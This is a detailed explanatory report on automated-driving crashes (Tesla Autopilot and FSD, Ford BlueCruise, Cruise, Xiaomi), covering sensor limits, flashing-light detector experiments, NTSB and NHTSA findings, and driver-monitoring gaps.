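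The best-supported candidate trigger is the stationary vehicle itself. All 16 crashes involved one, and car makers had admitted for years that their systems responded poorly to such vehicles. Because radar software discounts stationary echoes, the camera has to recognise the vehicle largely on its own, and often at an angle, since emergency crews park that way to shield people working behind the vehicle. If the vehicle blocks only part of the lane, the software also has to determine whether it is in the car's path.

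A cut-out makes this harder by leaving less time. It clearly mattered in Culver City, where the fire engine appeared three to four seconds before impact. Cut-outs are unlikely to explain most of the other crashes, because visibility averaged eight seconds, though that average could include a few cut-outs. A driver may also see flashing lights over the roofs of other cars well before the camera has a clear view of the vehicle blocking the lane.

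Darkness is harder to assess. Most of the first 11 crashes happened after dark, when cameras receive less light. But drivers may also be more tired at night, and traffic moves faster on empty roads. Nobody can tell how much of the pattern comes from the camera without knowing how many emergency scenes Teslas passed safely by day and by night. The investigation of the Ford BlueCruise crashes does provide recorded sensor data on a stationary car at night. Darkness is not necessary for such a crash, since the one in Culver City happened in the morning.

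Cones, flares and arrow boards let human drivers know that they need to change lane long before the blocked section. Software benefits from these markers only if it recognises them and its developer has specified a response, such as slowing down or moving over. If Tesla had specified none, that would be an insufficiency of specification, and the markers would have been a missed opportunity to avoid the hazard rather than the cause of a detection failure.

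Flashing lights were present at nearly all these scenes, but NHTSA had selected the crashes because they happened at emergency scenes, so the sample would contain flashing lights whether or not they affect the cameras. A fairer test would compare how often Autopilot hits stationary vehicles with and without flashing lights, relative to the number of each it encounters. NHTSA's published analyses don't include this comparison.

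In May 2018, a Tesla in Laguna Beach, California, hit a parked vehicle that had no lights on. NHTSA removed the case from its list of emergency-scene crashes because the vehicle was unlit and out of traffic. The Florida crashes with crossing lorries did not involve emergency lights either. Flashing lights were therefore not necessary for Autopilot to miss a large vehicle, though they may have made some crashes more likely.

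### The flashing-light experiments

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel and the Japanese company Fujitsu tested whether flashing lights alone can make a car harder to detect. For their first study, they bought five dashcams with driver-assistance features and used them only as cameras. WIRED's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*, reposted by Ben-Gurion University, reports that the researchers called the effect a "digital epileptic seizure". In a later version of the study, *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) added the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and a system from an unnamed manufacturer.

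The researchers ran the recordings through four popular open-source object detectors. A detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the system ignores anything below a chosen threshold.

In one test, the Tesla's camera recorded 30 seconds of video of a white Honda Civic with a red and blue light bar on it. While the lights were off, the detectors' confidence stayed above 0.9. When the lights came on, confidence fluctuated widely, and for three of the four detectors it fell below 0.4 at times. In one pair of frames, a detector's confidence was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

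The rhythm of these fluctuations is good evidence that the lights caused them. In a recording with a blue light, the detectors' confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor pointed at the same kind of light measured flashes at the same rate. Feldman and colleagues attribute the effect to lens flare, in which bright light scatters inside the lens and changes the car's colours in the image.

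The effect depended on the surroundings and the type of light, and was much stronger in the dark. In phone videos taken five metres from a grey Ford Fiesta, one detector's lowest confidence was 0.95 in the brightest daylight and 0.59 in complete darkness. With the blue light, that detector found the car in 90% of frames even at a confidence threshold of 0.9, but with the red and blue light, a fifth of the frames scored below 0.4.

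Tracking software might be expected to fill such gaps, but the researchers tried three trackers and none compensated for the lost detections.

These experiments carefully demonstrate a real weakness in the detectors tested. Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who was not involved, told WIRED that the research appeared sound. It is less clear whether the findings apply to the Tesla crashes. The researchers used Tesla's camera but could not obtain its detection software. Their detectors were trained on a general collection of photographs, whereas a car maker can train its own on footage of emergency scenes. Some of the crashed cars, including the one in Culver City, also had radar, which flashing lights do not affect. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the radar's failure to detect the parked vehicles still needs an explanation.

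A further doubt is that, with the red and blue light, the detector still gave the car a score of at least 0.4 in about four frames out of five. Over eight seconds, a driver-assistance system would have had many good frames in which to recognise the stopped vehicle early enough to brake. An occasional miss would normally delay braking by a fraction of a second.

Flashing could interfere more with braking if the software requires an unbroken run of detections before it brakes. If the required run is one second and every flash interrupts detection, then at 1.3 flashes a second the longest run lasts less than 0.8 seconds, and the software never confirms the vehicle. A half-second requirement might cause no trouble. It isn't publicly known which rule, if any, Tesla used. The crash data don't establish whether flashes interrupted detection, because late warnings could also result from slow recognition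 of any stationary vehicle.

Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, told WIRED that the type of vehicle could not be responsible because ambulances, police cars and fire engines have different shapes and sizes. But the vehicles in those crashes were also all standing in or beside a traffic lane. Nassi was more cautious about the overall conclusion, saying, "I do not claim that I know why Teslas crash into emergency vehicles".

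NHTSA told the researchers it knew of driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" when emergency lights were flashing in the car's path, but it did not name the systems or identify the lights as the cause.

The researchers also proposed a remedy called Caracetamol. It removes the flare from each image and passes the result to a copy of the detector trained on night scenes with added emergency lights. The original detector still processes the unaltered image, and the system combines both sets of detections, so the new detector can only add to the vehicles the original found.

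On videos of real emergency vehicles, combining extra training with flare removal raised the YOLOv3 detector's average confidence from 0.50 to 0.71. Every detection scored above 0.5, up from about half. For Faster R-CNN, the average rose from 0.63 to 0.81, but extra training alone raised it to 0.80. The third detector, SSD, improved only slightly. Flare removal takes about 5 milliseconds per image on the graphics processors tested, which is fast enough for use in a moving car.

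These averages don't show that the share of YOLOv3's detections scoring above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%, so a system with a strict threshold would miss more vehicles. The evaluation also measured confidence in real vehicles and did not count false positives, which could increase if a system keeps every detection from two detectors. The extra training still looks worthwhile because manufacturers can collect footage of emergency scenes and train on it without new hardware.

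### Tesla's update and the question of a recall

In late September 2021, a month after NHTSA opened PE21-020, Tesla sent some cars an over-the-air update to detect flashing emergency lights in low light. When a car detected such lights with Autopilot on, it alerted the driver and changed its speed.

Tesla's approach uses flashing lights as a sign of an emergency scene ahead, even if they interfere with recognizing a vehicle. The software can then slow down before it has identified each object. Tesla limited this to low light, which suggests that it considered darkness part of the problem, although flashing lights may simply be easier to detect against a dark background.

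On 12 October 2021, NHTSA (2021) asked Tesla whether it intended to file a recall for the update and, if not, what its technical or legal reasons were. US law requires a manufacturer to notify the agency within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about a safety defect. NHTSA told Tesla that this also applies to defects the manufacturer corrects with an over-the-air update. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021) reported that the agency also wanted a list of the events that had motivated the update.

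Unlike a quiet software update, a recall creates a public description of the defect, a list of affected cars and regular reports on how many have received the remedy. The most useful part of the letter for establishing what Tesla knew was a request to assess whether the update would have changed the timing or outcome of each crash already under investigation. An honest answer would have shown the extent to which better detection of the lights could help.

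NHTSA's summaries from 2022 and 2024 neither report the answer nor evaluate the update. The last of the 16 crashes, in Desert Center, California, happened in January 2022, after Tesla had begun distributing the update, but NHTSA does not say whether that car had the new software. The agency raised the same objection in RQ24-009. It noted that Tesla had released further updates that seemed to address the agency's concerns and said it would consider why they were not part of the recall.

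Tesla could have foreseen crashes at emergency scenes, whatever effect the lights had on the cameras. Before the Culver City crash, its manual already described the risk of hitting a stationary vehicle after the car ahead moves out of the lane. In that crash, the stationary vehicle was a fire engine. By the time the update appeared, NHTSA had reviewed 12 such crashes with the company. The strongest criticism is that for more than three and a half years, Tesla relied mainly on drivers to avoid a hazard described in its own manual, and measured their attention through the steering wheel.

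### A moving fire engine in San Francisco

When a fire engine is on its way to an emergency, an automated car must also predict where it will go. On the night of 17 August 2023, a Cruise robotaxi entered the junction of Polk and Turk streets in San Francisco on a green light, and a fire engine answering a call drove into it. An ambulance took the robotaxi's passenger to hospital with injuries that Cruise described as not severe.

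According to Cruise, the robotaxi recognised the fire engine almost as soon as it came into view and had picked out the siren from the background noise. But buildings at the corner hid the engine until late, and it was using the oncoming lane to get past traffic, which Cruise said made its path harder to predict. The robotaxi identified the risk of a collision but braked too late to avoid it.

If this account is accurate, the flashing lights did not prevent detection. The triggering condition was an emergency vehicle driving on the wrong side of the road and approaching from behind buildings, and the insufficiency was in predicting its path. The software in Tempe had a related weakness, since it expected objects in a traffic lane to follow that lane. Emergency vehicles often do not, and other drivers have to yield to them even on a green light.

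Cruise could easily have foreseen the condition, because fire engines routinely use the oncoming lane in a dense city and San Francisco's fire department had complained for months about robotaxis obstructing its crews. Emergency scenes also require a car to understand people directing traffic, and Waymo, another robotaxi company, later issued a recall over police hand signals. The day after the collision, Cruise agreed to a request from California's Department of Motor Vehicles to halve its fleet while the department investigated.

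## Stopped cars on dark highways: the Ford BlueCruise crashes

Eight days after the San Antonio crash, another Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph. At 3:16 am on 3 March 2024, the Ford was heading north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia with BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, in hands-free mode. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of the car.

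The NTSB investigated the two crashes together. In Philadelphia, unlike in San Antonio, the BlueCruise module saved its data, so investigators could check what the sensors had detected and when.

| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time and light | 9:48 pm, street lighting across all lanes | 3:16 am, little direct light at the crash site |
| Ford's speed at impact | 74.7 mph (limit 70) | 72.4 mph (work-zone limit 45) |
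| Rear lights of the stopped car | Some probably on | Some apparently on |
| Line of sight | 396 m, about 12 seconds | At least 160 m, about 5 seconds, if no traffic was in the way |
| Ford driver | No signs of intoxication; looked at the road for 1 of the last 5 seconds | Over the alcohol limit; faced forward, probably looking at a phone |
| Collision warning | No data | Requested in the last 0.2 seconds |
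| Braking or evasive steering | None | None |

At 74.7 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 130 metres to stop, a third of the distance over which the Honda was in view. In Philadelphia, the Ford approached at about 71 mph. At that speed, the same driver needs about 120 of the 160 metres, which leaves a small margin. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford was in the way for part of the approach, then swerved around the Elantra, lost control and hit the roadside barriers.

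The BlueCruise module saves only the last two seconds before a crash, so the NTSB could not determine when the Genesis left the lane or whether this crash was a cut-out like the one in Culver City. The agency ruled out a cut-out in San Antonio, where the driver ahead estimated that she changed lanes at least five seconds before the impact.

### The last two seconds in Philadelphia

BlueCruise combines radar and camera detections into a single estimate of the vehicle ahead, with a confidence score from 0 to 5. Emergency braking requires a score of 5. According to the NTSB, the module recorded the following:

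| Seconds before impact | Vehicle ahead, from radar and camera combined | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Moving, 71 m ahead and 4.7 m to the right | 0 |
| 1.8 | Moving, 71 m ahead and 5.1 m to the right | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | 0 |
| 0.4 | Stationary, 15 m (49 feet) ahead | 0 |
| 0.2 | Stationary, 8 m ahead | 0 |
| 0 | Stationary, at the point of impact | 0 |

The moving vehicle, in the centre lane just beyond the Elantra, was probably the Genesis leaving the Ford's path. The Elantra was in the same lane and closer, about 64 metres from the Ford, but it does not appear in the record. After the Genesis disappeared from the record, six readings in a row showed no vehicle ahead, while the distance to the Elantra shrank from about 51 to 19 metres. The module does not save data on objects other than the vehicle ahead, so the Ford could have been tracking the Elantra without treating it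 as the vehicle ahead.

The camera software, which assesses threats separately, detected none, although nothing was blocking the camera. The NTSB therefore thinks that the detection at 0.4 seconds probably came from the radar, and that radar alone may not have been enough to trigger emergency braking. Collision warnings don't require a minimum confidence score, and the system requested a warning in the last 0.2 seconds. Nobody knows whether the driver received it, but it would have been too late to help.

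An image from the camera one second before impact shows the Elantra in the left lane, about 30 metres away, and what looks like a person beside it. Investigators could make this out even in a saved copy of only 120 by 160 pixels, so darkness had not completely hidden the car from the camera, at least at that distance. The software still did not identify it as a threat. The image from two seconds before impact shows only lights or reflectors in the distance, so it is less clear how much the camera could have helped while there was still time to stop.

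A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 72 metres (236 feet) to stop from 71 mph, even if the brakes act immediately, and about 29 metres (95 feet) from 45 mph, the work-zone limit. If the Ford had braked fully from the moment it registered the Elantra, it would still have hit it at about 64 mph, rather than about 72 mph. Full braking starting two seconds before the impact would have reduced the impact speed to about 24 mph.

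The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the Ford would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash. This is reasonable, but it depends on the system detecting the Elantra from farther away at the lower speed. If the system had still detected the Elantra only 15 metres ahead, the Ford would have hit it at about 31 mph.

### Why neither braking system responded

Two functions could have slowed the car. One was adaptive cruise control, which does not respond to stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above a cut-off speed. The NTSB gives the cut-off as 65 mph, but NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), a summary of the regulator's inquiry, gives it as 62 mph. Both Fords were travelling faster than 65 mph.

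That left automatic emergency braking, which has no such cut-off for vehicles. For pedestrians, it works only up to 50 mph. The approaching car was going faster than that, so Ford had not designed the system to brake for the man standing beside the Elantra.

The cruise control's rule is an insufficiency of specification, although Ford adopted it because of a performance limit, the risk of false positives at long range. The emergency braking had a performance insufficiency, because it was meant to respond to stationary vehicles at any speed but did not recognise this one in time. Ford also allowed hands-free driving up to 80 mph, and between 65 and 80 mph emergency braking was the car's only automatic defence against a stationary vehicle in its lane.

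In both crashes, the triggering condition was a stationary car in a traffic lane at night, approached at more than 70 mph. It is hard to tell how much the darkness mattered, because street lights lit every lane in San Antonio and the missing data there make it impossible to check whether the sensors registered the Honda at all. Speed belongs in the description because it switches off one response and leaves less time for the other.

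### What Ford knew and what it told owners

Ford representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect current radar and camera systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in such conditions. They cited high speed, darkness, the movements of nearby vehicles and the limits of the sensors. In ISO 21448 terms, this is a known hazardous scenario.

Ford made that statement after the crashes, so it does not by itself prove what the company knew when it sold the cars. The condition was foreseeable, though, and the rule in the cruise control is better evidence of that. Ford could not have chosen a speed above which the car ignores stationary vehicles without considering that it might encounter one. Since August 2021, NHTSA had also been publicly investigating Teslas that hit stationary emergency vehicles.

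Ford's owner's manual was less clear. Ford stated that collision warning and emergency braking could detect vehicles, including stationary ones, up to the car's maximum speed. It warned of limited detection of "vehicles at night without tail lights", but the stopped cars in both crashes probably had some rear lights on. Ford also warned that the cruise control was "not a crash warning or avoidance system", but did not mention that above 65 mph it would not respond to stationary vehicles. A driver who had read the whole manual could still have expected the car to brake.

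Consumer tests did not reveal the problem, because testers approached stationary vehicles at much lower speeds. The NTSB lists the maximum speeds that applied when Ford built these cars:

| Testing programme | Top speed towards a stopped vehicle |
|---|---|
| NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program | 45 mph for warnings, 25 mph for braking |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), funded by US insurers | 25 mph for braking |
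| Euro NCAP | 49.7 mph |

The Mach-E performed well in all three programmes, but these results provided little evidence that the system could recognise a stopped car early enough on a highway. This is because a car braking at 7 m/s² needs only 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and 35 metres from 49.7 mph, compared with 75 metres from the speed of the Philadelphia impact. The IIHS raised its top test speed to 43 mph in 2025. Euro NCAP now tests cruise control against a stationary vehicle at up to 80.8 mph, so tests at highway speed are feasible, though it has not run them on the Mach-E.

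Drivers also reported close calls. NHTSA reviewed 32 crashes and 2,004 non-crash reports involving Ford and Lincoln models with BlueCruise or Ford's hands-on lane-centring system. Among the non-crash reports, it found a pattern of complaints that the cruise control had failed to slow for stopped or slow vehicles. Some drivers had to brake hard, and in other cases emergency braking intervened. These complaints suggest that the limitation surprised drivers, but the reports do not show how many warnings Ford had before February 2024, because not all 2,004 concerned this problem and NHTSA did not publish their dates.

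### What the new US braking rule requires

In May 2024, two months after the Philadelphia crash, NHTSA issued a safety standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127. Most new cars and other light vehicles must comply by 1 September 2029, according to the NTSB's March 2026 report. A car will have to avoid hitting a stationary or moving vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and 90.1 mph, emergency braking must activate, but the standard does not specify how much it must slow the car. The NTSB says these requirements also apply at night with low-beam headlights.

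The NTSB found that the standard addresses the circumstances of both crashes. However, the standard does not require a car to avoid a collision, or to slow by any particular amount, at the speeds the two Fords were traveling.

The NTSB illustrated the possible benefit with a car that begins braking 146 feet (45 metres) from a stopped vehicle, the distance in which it calculated a car could stop from 62 mph. If the car were travelling at 74 mph, braking at 1 *g* (9.8 m/s²) would reduce the impact speed to about 39 mph. One study the NTSB cites estimates that this reduction would lower the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision from about 76% to less than 1%.

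The benefit depends heavily on how hard the car can brake. In the same example, a car braking at 7 m/s² would hit at about 49 mph. The injury estimates also apply to people inside vehicles, and at least one of the two men killed in Philadelphia was outside his. The standard would have helped the men most if the Ford had been traveling at the work-zone limit of 45 mph, because at that speed it would have required the Ford to avoid the Elantra.

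### The drivers' responsibility

The NTSB named the Ford driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash, and attributed both failures to distraction and overreliance on the automation. In the Philadelphia crash, where the distraction was probably a phone, it also cited impairment from alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis. It estimated the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver to be impaired. She was also travelling 27 mph over the speed limit.

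There is a strong case for holding the drivers responsible. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system, and Ford told owners to keep their eyes on the road at all times. In San Antonio, the car ahead of the Ford changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda. In Philadelphia, before the impact, the driver of a Toyota Corolla in the next lane noticed a stopped car with its hazard lights on. The Ford driver in San Antonio received two alerts to look at the road in the 30 seconds before the crash. Neither Ford driver braked or steered, so closer attention might have prevented both collisions even with the same sensors and software.

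The people in the stopped cars may also have contributed. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was probably above 0.3 at the time of the crash, which may be why he had stopped in the centre lane, but the NTSB could not establish the reason.

None of this explains why the cars did not brake. The NTSB listed the system's failure to detect and respond to the stopped car as a contributing factor only in San Antonio, even though the evidence for that failure is much stronger in Philadelphia. In Philadelphia, the agency instead cited the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate speed control properly with BlueCruise. One can therefore accept the probable causes and still regard detection as a separate weakness that Ford should have addressed.

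### Driver monitoring

Ford used a camera on the steering column to check where the driver was looking. The system alerted the driver after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road, but a glance back of only 0.2 seconds could reset the timer.

In the last five seconds before the crash, the San Antonio driver looked at the navigation and entertainment screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each glance, he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

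Euro NCAP's current requirements would treat that pattern as distraction because they cover repeated glances away from the road that total 10 seconds within a 30-second period. A driver must then look at the road for two seconds to reset the count. The rule would probably have produced more warnings in San Antonio, but it might not have prevented the crash, because the driver received an alert eight seconds before impact and then went back to looking mostly at the screen.

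In Philadelphia, the monitoring system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash. Its only saved image shows her holding a dark, rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB tested this position in a stationary Mach-E, with a volunteer holding a phone either upright or sideways. Either way, when he looked at the phone, the system recorded him as watching the road. He was three inches taller than the driver, so the test was not an exact match, but it shows that a driver could look at a phone there without triggering an alert. The system was also not designed to detect drunkenness or drowsiness.

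These are performance insufficiencies in the safeguard, and they have their own triggering conditions. In San Antonio these were short glances back to the road, and in Philadelphia the condition was probably a phone held in the line of sight. The NTSB still considered Ford's camera an improvement on systems that rely only on steering-wheel torque, as Autopilot did in the earlier Tesla crashes. It also approved of Ford restricting hands-free driving to mapped, limited-access highways, the kind of restriction it had recommended after Williston.

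### Speed control

Ford restricted where drivers could use hands-free BlueCruise, but it was much less strict about speed. The Mach-E had an optional function, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, that adjusted the set speed to the speed limit. Drivers could use BlueCruise without it, or set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. In hands-on mode, BlueCruise worked at up to 113 mph.

The car's map still listed the usual 55 mph limit for the Philadelphia work zone, but the camera should have been able to read the 45 mph signs, and the system uses the camera's reading when the two disagree. With the speed-limit function on, the cruise control could have held at most 65 mph. The car was going faster than that, so the NTSB inferred that the function was off. Even from 65 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 60 metres to stop, so requiring drivers to switch the function on would have achieved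 little without also reducing how far above the limit it lets the car travel.

The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting drivers turn off emergency braking while using BlueCruise. Neither driver had done so, so this option did not affect either crash. The criticism of the permitted speed is more relevant, because Ford let drivers use hands-free mode at speeds where it did not expect the car to brake for a stationary vehicle at night. A lower maximum speed at night would have reduced that risk without new sensors, but it would have been less convenient and might have increased speed differences between cars.

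### The recommendations and NHTSA's inquiry

In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to improve driver monitoring in new vehicles, keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise use, and set speed tolerances that account for what the system can do. It requested a reply within 90 days, but it cannot compel Ford to make the changes. In its letter to Ford, the NTSB did not ask for better detection of stationary vehicles, a change to the cruise control's cut-off, or an update to cars already on the road. It separately asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what partial automation can handle.

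NHTSA, which could compel a recall, opened a preliminary inquiry into BlueCruise in April 2024. It upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA25001, on 17 January 2025, covering an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es. By then, it had found that BlueCruise's limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night "appear to be factors" in the crashes and in several near misses.

The agency then asked Ford for the information needed to narrow down the triggering condition. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), sent on 18 June, requests separate assessments of how closing speed, surrounding light, tail lights, flashing hazard lights, and the position and angle of the obstacle affect the system. It also asks why Ford limited braking at certain speeds, what alternatives it considered and what tests it had done.

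NHTSA defined the alleged defect as the system's failure "to avoid or mitigate a crash" with something in front of the car. This is broader than its approach in the first Autopilot inquiry, where it reasoned that the braking had performed as designed. As of December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published a final decision on BlueCruise, so the inquiry is probably still open.

### A detected obstacle in China

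A crash in Anhui province, China, shows that detecting an obstacle may not be enough at such speeds. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 under partial automation approached motorway roadworks at 116 km/h (72 mph). Barriers had closed its side of the road and diverted traffic to the other side. Xiaomi said in a public statement that the car detected the obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow down. The driver then took over, braking and steering, but the car hit a concrete barrier and three people died. Its last confirmed speed was 97 km/h (60 mph).

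According to Xiaomi's timeline, the collision came two to four seconds after the warning. Stopping from 116 km/h at 7 m/s² takes about 4.6 seconds, even if braking starts immediately. Xiaomi said the car's emergency braking was designed for vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers, and did not respond to obstacles such as cones and water-filled barriers. This limitation was an insufficiency of specification, whereas Ford's emergency braking was supposed to respond to a stopped car.

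In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a recall of about 117,000 Xiaomi SU7s, which the company would fix with a software update. The regulator said the motorway assistance might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle some extreme situations, which could increase the risk of a collision if the driver did not intervene in time.

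## Sun glare, fog and dust: Tesla's camera-only system

Shortly after 5 pm on 27 November 2023, two vehicles collided on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, and blocked the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the 4Runner and one of the helpers, 71-year-old Johna Story, who died at the scene, according to a police statement reported by KQED. The Tesla was using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system despite its name.

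TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that blinding sun had caused the first collision. ABC 17 News reports that the sun was also in the Tesla driver's eyes, and Carscoops describes video from the Tesla in which direct sunlight obscures the road ahead. Sunset was about 15 minutes away, so the sun was only two or three degrees above the horizon.

The Ford crashes happened at night, when a camera may get too little light. At Rimrock, both the camera and the driver got too much. Low sun can simultaneously blind the camera and the driver who is meant to catch its mistakes.

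### Nine crashes and a narrower question

Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened. According to NHTSA (2025), the company has blamed its many late crash reports on a data-collection problem that it says it has fixed.

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 into four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust as examples of what reduced the visibility. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency had by then identified nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured.

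NHTSA has not said how many of the nine crashes involved glare, fog or dust, and Rimrock is the only one with a detailed public account. The agency also requested data on 22 other incidents in December 2025 and 8 in March 2026, according to the headings of two Tesla letters, *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) and *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026). In its engineering analysis, NHTSA will also examine six recent crashes that may be related.

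The alleged defect narrowed during the inquiry. In October 2024 it was a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (Krisher, 2024) reports that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, welcomed this as a change from investigations that put responsibility on the driver. By March 2026 the alleged defect was a failure to detect that the cameras' view was impaired and to warn the driver. Tesla could in principle correct that with earlier warnings, without improving FSD's performance in glare. The driver would still have to avoid the crash, as with the 2023 Autopilot recall.

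### What glare, fog and dust do to an image

Light releases electrons in each pixel of a camera, and a pixel can hold only a limited number. Once it is full, it records the maximum value no matter how much more light arrives. If a white van and the bright sky behind it both fill their pixels, they look identical, and no later processing can separate them.

The camera can shorten its exposure to keep its pixels from filling up, but it then loses detail in the shadows. When the sun is ahead, the camera sees the shaded side of everything in front of the car. Suppose the back of a stopped car normally yields 400 electrons per pixel. The random variation in that count is roughly its square root, which is 20, or 5%. If the camera cuts the exposure to a hundredth, the count falls to 4 and the variation to 2, or 50%. Many car cameras combine long and short exposures to reduce this problem.

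Sunlight also scatters inside the lens and on a dirty windscreen, which adds light across the image and reduces its contrast. If the road has a brightness of 200 units and the back of a car 100, the car is 50% darker than the road. If scattered light adds 1,800 units to both, they measure 2,000 and 1,900, and the car is only 5% darker.

Fog and dust similarly reduce contrast outside the car. Particles scatter light from the object out of the camera's view and scatter other light into it, so contrast falls with distance as *e*^(−*βd*), where *d* is the distance and *β* depends on how thick the fog is. Meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. In fog with a visibility of 200 metres, *β* is about 0.015 per metre. An attentive driver needs about 105 metres to stop from 65 mph, and at that distance a vehicle has about a fifth of its normal contrast.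 At 50 metres it has nearly half, but that is too close for the driver to stop in time. Dust can be harder to anticipate because a gust may blow it across a road that was clear a second earlier.

NHTSA excludes conditions that the car can overcome on its own. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) says that wipers may deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure compensation with bright light. Glare therefore counts only when exposure compensation is not enough.

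### Noticing that the camera cannot see

Tesla relies on a function that NHTSA calls degradation detection to check whether the camera images are still clear enough and warn the driver if they are not. This perception task is separate from finding vehicles and people, and it can fail independently. When the software finds no vehicle in an image, degradation detection has to determine from that same image whether the road is empty or glare is hiding a stopped car.

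The detector must also warn the driver early. At 65 mph, an attentive driver needs about 3.6 seconds of warning to stop in time, including 1.5 seconds to react. If the warning comes one second before impact, the car hits the obstacle before the driver has touched the brake. Because the camera may miss the hazard itself, the detector has to warn when the view is poor, even if the road ahead turns out to be empty.

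A detector that warned every time the sun was low would soon annoy drivers. If it checked the image once a second and wrongly reported a problem in 1% of checks when the view was clear, an hour of clear driving would bring 36 false warnings. Reducing that to one every ten hours would require an error rate of 1 in 36,000 checks. Making the threshold stricter is an easier way to do this than improving the software, but the detector would then miss more real degradation.

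NHTSA is investigating this trade-off. In its July 2026 letter, the agency asked Tesla for the thresholds and error counts of two such detectors, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and for the number of fog, glare and dust examples in their training data. It also asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the software miss more real hazards.

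The same letter concerns a 2024 change to the "FSD Degraded" alert, in which Tesla switched its colour from red to yellow and removed the chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as too many false warnings, but its explanation is not public. The chime could alert a driver who was looking away from the screen, so the change needs strong evidence to support it.

The car can also respond by slowing down, as well as by warning the driver. If the software recognises a stopped vehicle only from 50 metres, a car with a half-second delay and braking of 7 m/s² can avoid it from about 52 mph or less, but not from motorway speed. Slowing down also helps a driver who is blinded by the same sun, whereas a warning alone leaves that driver to take over on a road that neither the driver nor the cameras can see.

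### NHTSA's findings

In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed by March 2026, FSD did not detect that ordinary road conditions were impairing the cameras, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses described more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

These are two separate performance insufficiencies. The software failed to detect vehicles, and the function meant to detect a poor view also failed or detected it too late. There may also be an insufficiency of specification, if Tesla never required the car to slow down when its view was poor. NHTSA has asked which conditions FSD recognises but continues to drive in, which make it hand over control, and which it cannot recognise.

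Tesla had meanwhile begun updating its degradation detection. According to the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it already been installed, but apparently not the other six. "Affected" could mean anything from a slightly earlier warning to no crash. NHTSA said its concerns applied to the system both before and after the update. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

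The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

Measuring how dangerous FSD is in poor visibility would require its crash rate in glare, fog or dust and the rate for human drivers in the same conditions. Nine known crashes among 3.2 million cars are not enough to calculate this. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help, but those totals are not broken down by visibility. The stronger evidence is a pattern repeated across the crashes, in which the car lost its view and the driver got little or no notice of it.

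### What Tesla knew, and when

The dates below come from NHTSA's documents.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla begins to drop radar and rely on cameras alone; introduces degradation detection by software update |
| November 2023 | Fatal crash at Rimrock |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the crash |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins developing an update to degradation detection |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens PE24031 |
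| April 2025 | Tesla says "direct photon counting" eliminates degradation from glare |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades the inquiry to EA26002 |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA asks for the papers behind "Radar Saves Us" |

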